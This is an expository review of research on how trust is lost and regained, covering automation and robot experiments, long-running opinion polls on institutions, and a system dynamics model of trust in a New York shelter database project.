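Researchers who study automation have tracked trust in a similar way since 1992, when John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment on a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could control two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell substantially after each fault.

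Lee and Moray predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. According to *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. A fault can still affect trust over several trials in such a model, because trust on each trial depends on trust on the one before. If 60 percent of any change in trust carries over to the next trial (an invented figure), a fault that lowers trust by 3 points still lowers it by 1.8 points one trial later and by about 1.1 points a trial after that. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports that the effects of faults were spread over several trials in experiments with the same kind of plant. An equation with this kind of carryover is the stock equation in discrete steps,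 and a carryover of 60 percent corresponds to an adjustment time of about two trials.

Participants may have reacted strongly because faults were rare, with only two in 60 trials. Yang and colleagues therefore made failures more common. Their 75 participants tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Failures still changed trust more than successes did.

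A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. By analogy, an institution might lose less trust over a mistake that happens to do no harm than over the same mistake when it does harm.

Arithmetic partly explains why trust reacts more to failures. Suppose that an aid is right 80 percent of the time and that trust in it has settled at 80. Use the simple stock equation with an adjustment time of ten trials, counting each success as a performance of 100 and each failure as 0. A success then raises trust by (100 − 80)/10 = 2 points, and a failure lowers it by (80 − 0)/10 = 8 points. The ratio is 4 to 1, although the equation treats gains and losses identically, because there are four successes to offset each failure when trust is level. For an aid that is right 90 percent of the time,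 the ratio would be 9 to 1. People therefore don't necessarily overweight failures just because a mostly reliable system's failures change their trust more than its successes do.

### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoided this problem by giving successes and failures separate weights. Their data came from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials over about an hour. The drones warned of threats in images and were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants reported their trust after every trial.

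The model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good evidence and β for bad evidence. Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities in that range, and the model's prediction is the average of the distribution:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds s to α, and a failure adds f to β. If f is larger than s, the person gives failures more weight than successes.

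To illustrate their model, Guo and Yang used s = 20 and f = 50. Suppose α and β both start at 100. The next table shows how one success or failure would change trust, on a scale of 0 to 100, at the beginning and after 100 tasks, 80 of them successful.

| | Trust before | After a success | After a failure | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 50.0 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 2.2 |
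| After 100 tasks | 60.7 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 3.8 |

The ratio of the weights is 2.5 in every row, but the ratio of the changes in trust differs from row to row because it depends on the current level of trust and how much evidence the person already has. A modeler who uses a ratio of changes from an experiment as the ratio of weights in a model will therefore usually get the wrong asymmetry.

If the system succeeds on a share r of its tasks, trust eventually settles at:

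long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

For r = 0.8 and the weights above, this is 16 / (16 + 10), or about 62 percent. With equal weights it would be 80 percent. In this model, giving extra weight to failures keeps people's trust permanently lower than the system's record would justify.

Guo and Yang estimated four numbers for each participant: s, f and the starting values of α and β. They tested the model on one participant at a time, using the other 38 to learn which values were plausible. They adjusted the values to fit that participant's trust ratings on the first ten trials and on every tenth trial after that. The predictions were off from reported trust by about 7 points out of 100 (a root mean square error of 0.072), compared with 10 points for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 14 for another existing model. Guo and Yang attribute the improvement partly to their model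 letting trust stabilize as experience accumulates.

For most participants f was larger than s, which is better evidence of asymmetry than the raw changes in trust. Guo and Yang plot the estimated weights but don't report their averages, so the result shows the direction of the asymmetry but gives no ratio of f to s. The 20 and 50 in their illustration are not estimates. Participants also differed considerably. Guo and Yang distinguish those whose trust followed the model from "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed.

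Guo and Yang's model is risky to apply to institutions for two reasons. First, only the totals matter, so a failure on the first task and a failure on the fiftieth have the same effect on trust by the hundredth. This fits poorly with the lasting damage that Lount and colleagues found after early breaches. Second, the totals never shrink, so any single event eventually has almost no effect, and trust in a court with a century of good judgments could survive nearly any scandal. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the system's ability is constant, but people who suspect that an institution has changed have good reason to discount its old record.

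*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust in a robot that failed and then apologized. When the robot failed at delivering construction materials after an earlier success, trust fell by 19.5 points to 57.0. After it displayed a sad face and apologized, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In another construction task, trust fell by 20.1 points and the apology recovered 38 percent of the loss. These apologies worked better than the one in the trust game, perhaps because participants had not lost money and had less reason to suspect bad intentions.

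### Comparing the ratios

The table below lists ratios of loss to gain, including the news studies for comparison. Schweitzer and colleagues' game does not yield a ratio, because the betrayals came before any trust had built up.

| Study | Loss compared with gain | Unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Eiser | One bad event and one good event | Predicted change in rating | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| White and Eiser | One bad policy and one good policy | Predicted change in rating | 1.0 to 1.2 |
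| Liang | One bad story and one good story | Standard deviations | 1.9 |
| *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* | One failure and one apology | Points of rated trust | 2.3 and 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | One failure and one success | Points on a scale of 0 to 100 | Above 1 |
| Guo and Yang | Weight of a failure and of a success | Evidence added to β or α | Above 1 for most people |
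| Lount and colleagues, cooperation after later breaches | Good trials needed to offset one defection | Trials | About 2.5 or fewer |
| Lount and colleagues, ratings after the latest breach | Good trials needed to offset one defection | Trials | More than 15 |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. White and Eiser's figures for events and Liang's figure are the most comparable, since both measure the immediate effect of one item of news and the units cancel out in the ratio. The robot figures compare the trust lost after a failure with the trust regained through words, so they indicate how well an apology works, not how much trust a later success would have restored. Yang and colleagues' result is partly an arithmetical effect of the aid being mostly reliable. Guo and Yang's ratio of weights would be the most useful for a model, but it has no published value.

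The last two rows come from the same research with the same two defections, but the ratio for cooperation and the ratio for ratings differ by a factor of at least six. A single number is unlikely to describe both, and none of the ratios measures how quickly trust falls or recovers over time.

### From the laboratory to institutions

The experiments show that trust can recover and that lies can impair its recovery, but they offer little help in choosing an adjustment time in years. They lasted between about an hour and three days, whereas institutions gain and lose trust over years. Counting events instead of time does not solve this problem. An adjustment time of 1.3 rounds would become 1.3 years for someone who deals with the tax office once a year, but the same calculation gives an implausible adjustment time of less than a day for a bus company that someone uses twice a day. People probably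 learn less from each event when events are frequent, and they may forget or reinterpret events that are a year apart.

Participants also observed everything their partner did. In the trust game, even when they kept the money, they learned what the partner would have returned, so distrust did not prevent them from seeing any good behavior. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favors recovery. Most people learn about a ministry from news reports, which leave out most of its ordinary work and which they may not believe. Conditions are closer to those in the laboratory when an independent auditor publishes an institution's results, provided that people read them and trust the auditor.

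The timing results are probably most relevant to new institutions. An agency that fails in its first months could be distrusted for longer than an established one that makes the same mistake. The analogy to older institutions is weak because ten good trials are very different from decades of experience. Lount and colleagues doubt that ten rounds can represent even a week of working with a colleague, and they suspect that real reactions to a breach are stronger than those they observed.

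Finally, participants judged the same partner throughout, so those who were lied to had reason to think that the liar was still making the decisions. An institution can dismiss the officials responsible, and people may then trust it again sooner than the deception result suggests. But they may also decide that the organization attracts or rewards dishonest people, and then new staff would make little difference. An experiment could test this by replacing the partner after the breach with another member of the same team. If trust jumped back, the model should assign most of the loss to the officials and restore that trust when they leave.

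## What long survey series show about falls and recoveries

Experiments on broken trust last hours or days, but pollsters have asked some questions about institutions for more than half a century. In *Can political trust be rebuilt?*, Viktor Orri Valgarðsson sums up a common reading of the record: trust is "easy to break and difficult to rebuild". The polls support this much better if it means that trust rises about as fast as it falls but usually stops short of its old level than if it means that trust falls faster than it rises.

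### The main series

The longest American series began in 1958, when the National Election Study, an academic survey, asked people how often they trusted the government in Washington. Other pollsters later asked the question too, and the Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) lists all their results.

Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports the 2026 results of a yearly poll on confidence in specific institutions, such as banks and the police. The General Social Survey, which the research organization NORC has run since 1972, asks a similar question about the people in charge of institutions. *Long term, short term*, a 2025 blog post, traces that question to a national Harris Poll in 1967. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) uses a poll that has covered more than 140 countries since 2006.

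| Series | Question | Start | Frequency | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. trust in government | How often do you trust the government in Washington to do what is right? | 1958 | Mostly every two years at first, often several times a year since 1976 | 17% "just about always" or "most of the time" (September 2025) |
| Gallup, U.S. institutions | How much confidence do you have in each institution? (four answers offered) | 1973 | About yearly | Average of 27% "a great deal" or "quite a lot" for 14 institutions (June 2026) |
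| General Social Survey | How much confidence do you have in the people running each institution? (three answers) | Early 1970s | Now every two years | Average confidence below its 1967 level for all institutions except organized labor (2024) |
| Gallup, World Poll | Do you have confidence in the national government, courts, banks and so on? | 2006 | Yearly | Median of 47% for national governments in liberal democracies (2025) |

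Several European and international series are less useful for studying recovery. The European Social Survey has asked people since 2002 to rate their trust in institutions from 0 to 10, but only every two years. The OECD's Trust Survey began in 2021, too recently to show a full fall and recovery. Edelman, a public relations firm, publishes a yearly barometer that covers business, the media and charities as well as government.

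The speed of falls and recoveries is safer to measure from polls by the same organization, because a change of pollster can look like a change in trust. In October 2008, 31 percent of the National Election Study's respondents said they trusted the government at least most of the time, compared with 17 percent in a CBS/New York Times poll. In 2002, CBS and the Times found 38 percent in early September and the National Election Study found 55 percent in the autumn. Joining those two figures would show trust rising 17 points within weeks. Bell smooths the series by averaging three surveys at a time, which helps in estimating the level of trust but blurs sudden changes.

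Small differences in wording and sampling matter too. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks registered voters how often they trust the federal government "to do the right thing", and includes "rarely or never" among the answers. It put trust at 24 percent in November 2025, two months after Pew found 17 percent among all adults. Silva (2025) reports that a survey for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service put confidence in federal institutions at one in three that year. Although none of these figures is wrong, they can't be used to extend one another's series.

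*America's Social Mirror* (NORC, 2025) explains that the pandemic led the General Social Survey to start combining face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires, which it still does. The survey also introduced new weights to offset falling response rates. *Eroding Confidence in Knowledge-Based U.S. Institutions*, a conference paper based on the survey, treats the pandemic as a turning point for confidence. That may well be right, but some people will admit distrust more readily online than to an interviewer, so part of any drop at that point could come from the new method. NORC's experiments found equivalent results whichever method it offered first, but this does not show how either version differs from the old interviews.

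### Vietnam, Watergate and the slow fall

The largest fall in the American series took 16 years. In 1964, 77 percent of Americans trusted the government at least most of the time. By late 1972, during the Vietnam War, the figure was 53 percent. It dropped to 36 percent by late 1974, after the Watergate scandal had forced President Nixon out of office, and to 25 percent in 1980. Bell also cites the worsening economy of the 1970s as a cause.

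The National Election Study's own polls, which avoid differences between pollsters, divide into three long falls and two long rises.

| Period | Trust at start | Trust at end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1980 | 77% | 25% | −3.3 points |
| 1980–1984 | 25% | 44% | +4.8 points |
| 1984–1994 | 44% | 22% | −2.2 points |
| 1994–2002 | 22% | 55% | +4.1 points |
| 2002–2012 | 55% | 22% | −3.3 points |

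Both rises were faster than any of the falls. The attacks of September 11, 2001 contributed to the second rise, but trust had already doubled to 44 percent by 2000. Trust gained 33 points in eight years during that rise, then took ten years to lose them.

These long averages could hide sudden collapses, which would show up over shorter intervals. The study included the question every two years from 1964 to 2004, which gives 20 intervals. Trust fell in 12 of them, by an average of 7.2 points, and rose in eight, by an average of 6.9 points. The two biggest changes were falls of 17 points around Watergate and 13 points between 1988 and 1990, while no rise exceeded 11 points. But the typical fall and the typical rise were about the same size, so trust ended up 31 points lower mainly because it fell more often.

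The equal speeds of decline and recovery are evidence against a model in which trust always falls much faster than it rises, but they don't refute it, because the polls don't separately measure how well governments performed. If governments improved more sharply in the 1980s and 1990s than they had deteriorated in the 1960s and 1970s, trust could have recovered as fast as it fell even though people were slow to reward improvement. That history seems unlikely, but a modeler would need data on the economy, wars and scandals to rule it out.

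### Sudden rises that did not last

The fastest large changes in the series were upward. In CBS/New York Times polls, trust rose from 25 percent in late October 1990 to 47 percent in early March 1991, just after the Gulf War. In 2001 it rose from 31 percent in January to 55 percent in late October, after the September attacks. No pollster on Bell's list recorded a drop of more than 20 points in under a year.

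Neither rise lasted. The first had disappeared by October 1992, when the same pollsters found 22 percent. After the 2001 peak, they found 48 percent in early December, 46 percent in late January and 38 percent by July 2002. In Pew's polls, trust rose from 17 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and had fallen back to 20 percent by August.

Trust gained in the crisis was soon lost, but it had risen just as quickly, so the episode does not support the saying about foot and horseback. The simple stock equation can reproduce both changes with the same adjustment time if people's view of the government improved sharply and then returned to normal. If trust was moving from late October 2001 toward 36 percent, the level these pollsters found in July 2003, its fall from 55 to 38 percent in about 8.6 months implies an adjustment time of just under four months. If it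 was moving toward the 31 percent of January 2001, the adjustment time is seven months.

An adjustment time of a few months fits the decades after Watergate much less well. If trust adjusted that quickly, it would have returned to its 1964 level within a year or two of government performance recovering to where it was that year. Trust never returned to that level; the highest single reading after the September 11 attacks was 60 percent, and no poll since 2008 has reached 30 percent. Either Americans have thought badly of their government's performance for most of 50 years, or their answers combine a feeling about current events that changes within months with a basic opinion of government that changes over many years.

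A model could represent the second possibility with a fast stock and a slow stock, with polls measuring their sum. This would explain why a crisis can raise trust by 20 points without lasting benefit. It would also mean that the adjustment time estimated from one crisis is wrong for a simulation of several decades.

### Partial recoveries

Gallup's series on confidence in institutions provides better evidence that lost trust is hard to regain. Average confidence has fallen since 1979 in several steep drops. It partly recovered after the drops of the early 1980s and early 1990s, but the mid-2000s drop lasted much longer. Gallup concludes that recoveries have rarely brought confidence back to its previous highs, so each downturn has ended lower than the one before.

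American banks are the clearest case of confidence falling quickly and recovering slowly. In Gallup's yearly figures (2026), confidence in banks fell from 49 percent in 2006 to 22 percent in 2009. It took 11 years to climb back to 38 percent, with half of that gain coming in 2020 alone, and by June 2026 it was down to 28 percent. Confidence in organized religion fell from 60 percent in 2001 to 45 percent in 2002, recovered only to 53 percent, and has since drifted down to 33 percent.

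Confidence in other institutions has risen faster than it fell. Confidence in the medical system rose from 36 to 51 percent in 2020 and was back to 38 percent two years later. Confidence in public schools rose by 12 points in the same year and lost the whole gain by 2022. Confidence in the military rose from 66 percent in 2001 to 82 percent in 2003, then took four years to fall back to 69 percent.

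Picking out striking cases can support almost any conclusion, so a count of all the changes is more informative. From 1998 to 2026, Gallup's table gives 390 yearly changes for the 14 core institutions:

| | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of yearly changes | 188 | 152 |
| Average size | 3.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Changes of 8 points or more | 16 | 9 |
| Changes of 10 points or more | 6 | 6 |

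Falls were more common than rises and slightly larger, and in the other 50 cases the figure did not change. If confidence usually fell sharply and then recovered slowly, the table should contain a few large falls and many small rises. It does contain more falls than rises of eight or nine points, which partly fits this pattern. But the very largest changes were as often rises as falls, and small rises were not especially common.

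Sampling error weakens this test because it produces many changes of two or three points in both directions on its own, which makes the average fall and the average rise look more alike than the real changes were. Confidence in different institutions also often moves together, as it did in 2007 and 2022, so the 390 changes provide much less information than 390 independent observations would. The averages probably rule out a typical fall several times as large as a typical rise, but not one that is, say, 1.5 times as large.

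Recovery may also have been incomplete because people think the institutions have got worse. Gallup lists recessions, inflation, the Iraq War, clergy abuse scandals and growing polarization among the likely causes of the declines. With that many bad events, trust would have ended up lower even if it were gained as fast as it is lost.

According to Gallup's World Poll, confidence in banks also fell in other liberal democracies after the 2008 crisis, but it has since returned to its earlier highs, even in the countries that the crisis hit hardest. This makes it harder to blame human psychology for the slow American recovery, since people in those countries presumably weigh good and bad news much as Americans do. The difference is more likely due to what the banks and governments did afterwards, or to American politics. A model that used the slow recovery time fitted to American banks would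 have predicted a much longer slump in Europe than the one that occurred.

### When the other party takes over

Laboratory players usually judge the same partner throughout, but voters regularly see new people take charge of the government. Bell notes that since the 1970s, trust in the American government has been consistently higher among supporters of the president's party. When the presidency passes to the other party, one side gains trust and the other loses it. Both sides are reacting to the same event, so the change is a useful test of asymmetry between gains and losses.

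The next table compares polls before and after each change of party since 1992, using two polls by the same organization each time. It leaves out 2001 because the first poll after that year's inauguration came after the September attacks.

| New president | Polls compared | New president's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | June 1992 and March 1993 | +15 | −20 |
| Obama | October 2008 and August 2009 | +22 | −7 |
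| Trump | October 2015 and April 2017 | +17 | −11 |
| Biden | August 2020 and April 2021 | +24 | −19 |
| Trump | May 2024 and February 2025 | +9 | −20 |

The average gain was 17 points and the average loss was 15. The figures for Obama are the least reliable, because the earlier poll took place during the financial crash, when Republicans had little trust left to lose. Starting from July 2007 instead gives a gain of 16 points and a loss of 19 for Obama, and changes the overall averages to a gain of 16 and a loss of 18. Either way, partisans gained about as much trust as they lost, usually within months in both cases.

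Trust in government among Republicans rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 26 percent by September 2025, without a decade of good conduct by officials. This seems to be fairly strong evidence that low trust in government is not inherently hard to raise. However, Republicans were judging different officials rather than forgiving the ones they had distrusted, so the result applies to the replacement of a government and may be of little relevance to one that tries to win back trust while staying in office.

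These answers may also have little to do with trust in the sense of willingness to be vulnerable. Some respondents may just be expressing support for their party. The shifts extend to institutions that the president does not run. Gallup found that after the change of president in 2025, Republicans' average confidence in nine institutions rose by nine points and Democrats' fell by five. In 2026 the parties differed by 40 points on both the Supreme Court and organized religion.

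National averages hide most of the change in trust within each party. Between May 2024 and February 2025, overall trust in the government fell by five points, while Democrats' trust fell by 20 and Republicans' rose by nine. A model of American trust therefore needs a separate stock for each party, with the party in power as an input.

### Institutions that did not decline

In the world's democracies taken together, trust in parliaments fell by about 9 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in governments fell by about 7. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. These mixed results are evidence against trust being fragile everywhere, since most institutions should then have lost it over the decades.

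A strong negativity bias, combined with steady news coverage of police mistakes, some of them deadly, should have eroded trust in the police as well. One explanation for why it did not is that people judge the police partly by their own safety and their own dealings with officers, whereas they know parliaments mostly through the news and through parties they oppose. Within countries, trust in parliament and trust in the police have moved almost independently over time, with a correlation below 0.2, so a model with one stock for "institutional trust" would miss much of what happened.

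Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies over the periods for which surveys exist and rose in six, including Denmark, New Zealand and Switzerland. In many Latin American countries, trust rose until the early 2010s and then fell steeply, which is close to what we would expect if trust is lost faster than it is gained. Trust in parliament also dropped sharply in much of southern Europe around the financial crisis.

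The choice of dates affects the picture considerably. Gallup finds that confidence in national governments worldwide is about where it was 20 years ago. In liberal democracies it has climbed from a low of 35 percent in 2012 to 47 percent, slightly less than a point a year. A researcher who starts in 1990 and stops in 2019 will therefore see mainly decline, and one who starts in 2012 will see mainly recovery. Gallup names the United States, the United Kingdom and France as exceptions to the generally stable or rising pattern, and much of the research on declining trust concerns exactly those countries. (The highest confidence in governments, 62 percent, is in autocracies, where people may not feel free to give an honest answer.)

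### Old respondents and new ones

All of these series use a new sample of people each time, so average trust can fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose that the older people who leave the population have an average trust of 70, that the young adults who replace them have an average of 40, and that nobody changes their mind. If 1.5 percent of the adult population is replaced each year, average trust falls by 0.45 points a year, or 13.5 points in 30 years. (These figures are invented.) A modeler might mistake this decline for people slowly losing trust in response to bad performance. *Confidence in Institutions* is one of a series of analyses of the General Social Survey that try to separate such generational effects from the effects of particular periods.

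Panel surveys, which go back to the same people, avoid this problem. Eiser, Spears and Webley (1989) surveyed the same people about nuclear power before and after the Chernobyl disaster, so the modest shift they found in attitudes was a real change of opinion. The worst accident in the industry's history should have had a far larger effect if a single mishap could destroy trust instantly.

This case is limited as evidence. The reactor was in the Soviet Union, so people elsewhere could believe that their own plants were better designed and better run. A comparable accident at a nearby plant might have changed many more minds. The study also had only one survey before the accident and one after it, so it captures only the loss. Measuring the speed of recovery would have required surveying the same people several more times.

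The other well-known exception does include a recovery. Between 1996 and 2000, the British public heard a series of alarming stories about food. In March 1996 the government announced that eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", might have given people a fatal brain disease, and sales of British beef fell by 40 percent. In 1998 a scientist said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. The following year, a study suggested that pollen from modified corn could harm monarch butterflies. In May 2000 the public learned that farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified canola seed on up to 600 farms.

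James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, to track trust in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. In Britain, the share of respondents with confidence in them fell from 40 percent in 1996 to 34 percent in 1999, then rose to 50 percent by 2002. Trust in each of the three groups fell and then rose. Slovic's account of asymmetry predicts the fall, but it also predicts a slow recovery, and trust rose by 16 points in three years after falling by 6 in the previous three.

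James and Marks explain the rebound partly by people's knowledge of science, which was strongly related to whether they trusted those in charge, and partly by confirmatory bias. Their account of the news suggests a simpler reason, which is that people who had heard a series of false alarms may have decided that the regulators had been right all along. Coverage of biotechnology in agriculture peaked in 1999 and then became more positive. None of the feared harms to health had materialized, mainstream scientific societies had generally discredited the potato study, and field studies did not confirm the danger to butterflies.

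If so, the case shows that trust can return quickly when the accusations against an institution turn out to be mostly unfounded, which is easier than recovering from a proven failure. The seed mix-up is a partial exception, since it was a real failure of control and trust still rose afterward. The BSE announcement may also have already lowered trust by the time of the 1996 survey, in which case some of the later rise was a delayed recovery from that crisis. With only three surveys, each of different people, it is impossible to tell.

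## System dynamics models of trust in organizations and governments

In the simple stock equation, trust follows performance, and the modeler decides how performance changes. In practice, trust also affects performance. People who distrust an agency tell it less, so the agency knows less about what they need. System dynamics models can include such feedback loops, and one well-documented example concerns a database of homeless shelters.

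### The shelter project

In 1998 New York State's Bureau of Housing Services, which certifies and inspects homeless shelters, began working with shelter providers on a shared database called the Homeless Information Management System. Most providers were nonprofits, and they had good reasons to be wary. Luna-Reyes explains in *Trust and Collaboration in Interagency Information Technology Projects* that the database could have helped the state control or even eliminate programs, and that providers sometimes competed for money and clients. The bureau had the authority to demand the data but chose to win the providers over. The Center for Technology in Government, which helps state agencies with new technology, organized the work. After a little over two years, the participants had a working prototype.

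The center's staff observed the project, interviewed participants and reviewed documents, and participants later helped build the model in group sessions. These sources gave Luna-Reyes some numbers, such as 132 potential participants, and about 100 contacts a month between each member of an existing technology committee and the others. He also learned from them why providers hesitated and what changed their minds. But the sources did not include repeated measurements of trust, so he had no observed trust curve to fit the model to.

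To model how providers joined, he started from an equation that marketing researchers use for the spread of a new product:

people joining per month = a × (N − X) + b × X × (N − X)

N is the number of people who could join, and X is the number who already have. The first term covers people who join because someone outside the group contacts them, and the second covers those who join after hearing about the project from a participant. Luna-Reyes then made joining also depend on trust in the bureau, and let distrustful providers leave.

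In the simulation, only about 20 of the 132 providers joined. Some stayed out because they distrusted the project, but others trusted the process enough to leave it to the committee's core members, who they felt already represented them. Participation is therefore a poor measure of trust, even within the model.

### How the model calculates trust

*Towards a Theory of Interorganizational Collaboration* (Luna-Reyes and Andersen, 2007) treats the providers' trust in the bureau as a probability of acting, from 0 to 1, which is fairly close to a willingness to be vulnerable. The model calculates trust at each moment from stocks of what the providers know and how many good and bad experiences they have had with the bureau, so trust is not itself a stock. This resembles the skeptic's view that people store memories and form a new judgment each time.

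Trust is a weighted average of two parts:

trust = w × perceived trustworthiness + (1 − w) × calculative trust

In *Trust and collaboration in interorganizational information technology projects in the public sector*, Luna-Reyes defines calculative trust as the ratio of perceived benefit to perceived risk. Perceived trustworthiness depends on the share of remembered experiences that were good. The weight w given to this share rises as the providers get to know the bureau. Providers who know little about the bureau rely mostly on a neutral opinion of 0.5.

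The next table shows the main values in the version that represents the real project.

| Quantity (0 to 1) | At the start | Later | What happened in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 0.1 | Moves toward 0.9 | Providers asked "What's in it for us?" and later saw that they could compare their services |
| Perceived risk that clients' records would leak | 1 | Falls, but not below 0.3 | The state's commissioner wrote a letter committing it to confidentiality |
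| Perceived risk that the state would use the data to decide funding | 0 | Moves toward 0.5 | Providers noticed this risk only as they learned more |
| Share of good experiences | 0.2 | Depends on the bureau's conduct | Providers had bad memories of an earlier project |

The interviews support the direction of each change, but the numbers are assumptions, on scales for risk and benefit that Luna-Reyes calls arbitrary. For example, the share of 0.2 comes from giving each provider 20 bad experiences and 5 good ones.

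As a rough example, suppose that w is 0.225, the value Luna-Reyes gave to the providers' initial knowledge of the bureau. (Using it directly as the weight is a simplification.) Perceived trustworthiness is then 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 0.43, and calculative trust is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1. Trust is 0.225 × 0.43 + 0.775 × 0.1, or about 0.17. If the providers came to see a benefit of 0.5 instead of 0.1, trust would rise to about 0.48 without any change in the bureau's behavior.

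That result points to a weakness in the definition. A provider who badly wants the database may be willing to take part without thinking any better of the bureau. Mayer and colleagues would probably treat the expected benefit as a reason to take a risk, separate from trust in the other party. A modeler who borrows this equation for a court or a ministry should keep the two parts separate, or a service that becomes more useful will appear to have become more trusted.

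### The four main loops

Two reinforcing loops can build trust. Providers who trust the bureau take part in the work, which teaches them what the project could do for them. If the benefits are better than they expected, calculative trust rises and more of them take part. Working together also gives them experience of the bureau, and if it treats them well, its perceived trustworthiness rises too.

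Two balancing loops can stop this growth. Providers who take part may discover risks they had not thought of, such as the use of the data in funding decisions, or they may have bad experiences with the bureau. Both reduce trust, and participation then falls. If the bad discoveries continue, the reinforcing loops start to work in reverse, with less trust leading to less contact and fewer chances to repair trust.

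The bureau can affect the outcome by learning what the providers need. Providers who trust the bureau also tell it more, which helps it act in ways they approve of. In *Knowledge sharing and trust in collaborative requirements analysis*, Luna-Reyes, Black and colleagues (2008) analyzed a simpler model of such a project and concluded that trust can depend on how quickly the participants share knowledge.

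Another loop represents confirmatory bias. Providers whose experiences have been mostly good tend to overlook bad ones, and vice versa. Early experiences can therefore have lasting effects, as in the experiments by Lount and colleagues, although the bias in the model depends on the balance of all experiences so far and gives the first few no special weight.

### Five alternative projects

Luna-Reyes ran the model for 15 simulated months, first with the values above and then in five alternative scenarios.

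| Scenario | What he changed | Trust in the bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Real project | Nothing | Starts low and rises |
| Unknown partner | Providers begin with no knowledge of the bureau | Stays low for longer, then rises quickly |
| Overrated benefit | Perceived benefit starts at 0.9, but the true benefit is 0.1 | Falls to the lowest final level |
| Underrated risk | Perceived risk starts at 0.3, but the true risk is 0.8 | Rises to the highest final level |
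| Overrated benefit and underrated risk | Both of the changes above | Falls at first, then stays just above 0.5 |
| Indifferent bureau | The bureau makes no effort to meet providers' needs | Rises until month 13, then begins to fall |

Reinforcing loops cause the slow start with an unknown partner. When trust is low, few providers take part, so providers learn little about the bureau and trust stays low. The bureau and the center respond by contacting more providers, which reduces the fear of leaks and breaks this cycle. Trust then rises faster than it would have without the delay. If an agency simply waited for trust to develop, trust would stay low for much longer.

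Trust ended highest in a scenario where the true risk was greater than in the real project. Providers who saw little risk at first joined early and had time to learn that the bureau treated them well. By the time they recognized the risk to their funding, their experience of the bureau's good conduct outweighed their concern. In this model, an institution can benefit when people underestimate a danger, as long as it behaves well once they are involved.

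The case of the indifferent bureau is more troubling because providers' overall trust kept rising for more than a year, even as they gradually came to see the bureau as less trustworthy. Their trust was slightly lower than in the real project, so the bureau and the center made more effort to recruit them, which reduced the perceived risk. Lower trust also slowed their learning about the bureau, so they kept giving its actual conduct little weight. Providers began to leave only at the very end of the run, which Luna-Reyes extended to confirm that trust and collaboration were then declining together.

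If real projects work this way, researchers could not use a first-year survey to distinguish an honest agency from one that was only good at reassuring people. Luna-Reyes concludes more mildly that short projects may end before trust based on experience can develop, and that such projects may depend on mechanisms the model leaves out.

Luna-Reyes also concludes that reducing perceived risk appears to start a collaboration more effectively than raising hopes about its benefits. The five published scenarios support this only weakly. In both scenarios where providers began with high hopes, he also cut the true benefit from 0.9 to 0.1, so their disappointment may explain the poor results. A fairer comparison would raise the initial hopes and leave the true benefit high. He tested the model's sensitivity to each constant separately, and those tests may support his conclusion better.

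### Whether the model makes trust easier to lose

The equations in Luna-Reyes's paper have no separate rate for losing trust. They also weight the stock of good experiences and the stock of bad ones equally, although White and Eiser's respondents gave a bad event about twice the weight of a good one.

Even so, the model can produce asymmetry in several ways. The simplest comes from using the share of experiences that were good. A provider with 5 good experiences out of 25 has a share of 20 percent. Another good one would raise it by 3.1 points, and another bad one would lower it by 0.8. For a provider with 20 good experiences out of 25, another good one would raise the share by only 0.8 points, while a bad one would lower it by 3.1, about four times as much. The same arithmetic made failures seem so powerful in the experiments with mostly reliable automated aids.

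A less obvious asymmetry comes from differences in how quickly people discover the truth. Perceived benefit moves toward the true benefit just as trust moves toward performance in the simple stock equation, but the adjustment time gets shorter as the providers learn more about their own needs. They learn mainly by taking part, so those who expect too much of a project join it and soon find out that they were wrong, while those who expect too little stay away and may take years to find out.

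Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adjustment time is two months for participants and eight months for everyone else. One group takes part because it thinks the benefit is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, and another stays out because it thinks the benefit is 0.1 when it is really 0.9. After four months, the first group's estimate has fallen by 0.69 and the second group's has risen by 0.31. Undeserved trust disappears about twice as fast as deserved trust develops, even though neither group gives extra weight to bad news.

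This explanation requires no bias in how people weigh what they learn. Unlike negativity bias, it predicts that trust in an institution people cannot avoid will rise about as fast as it falls.

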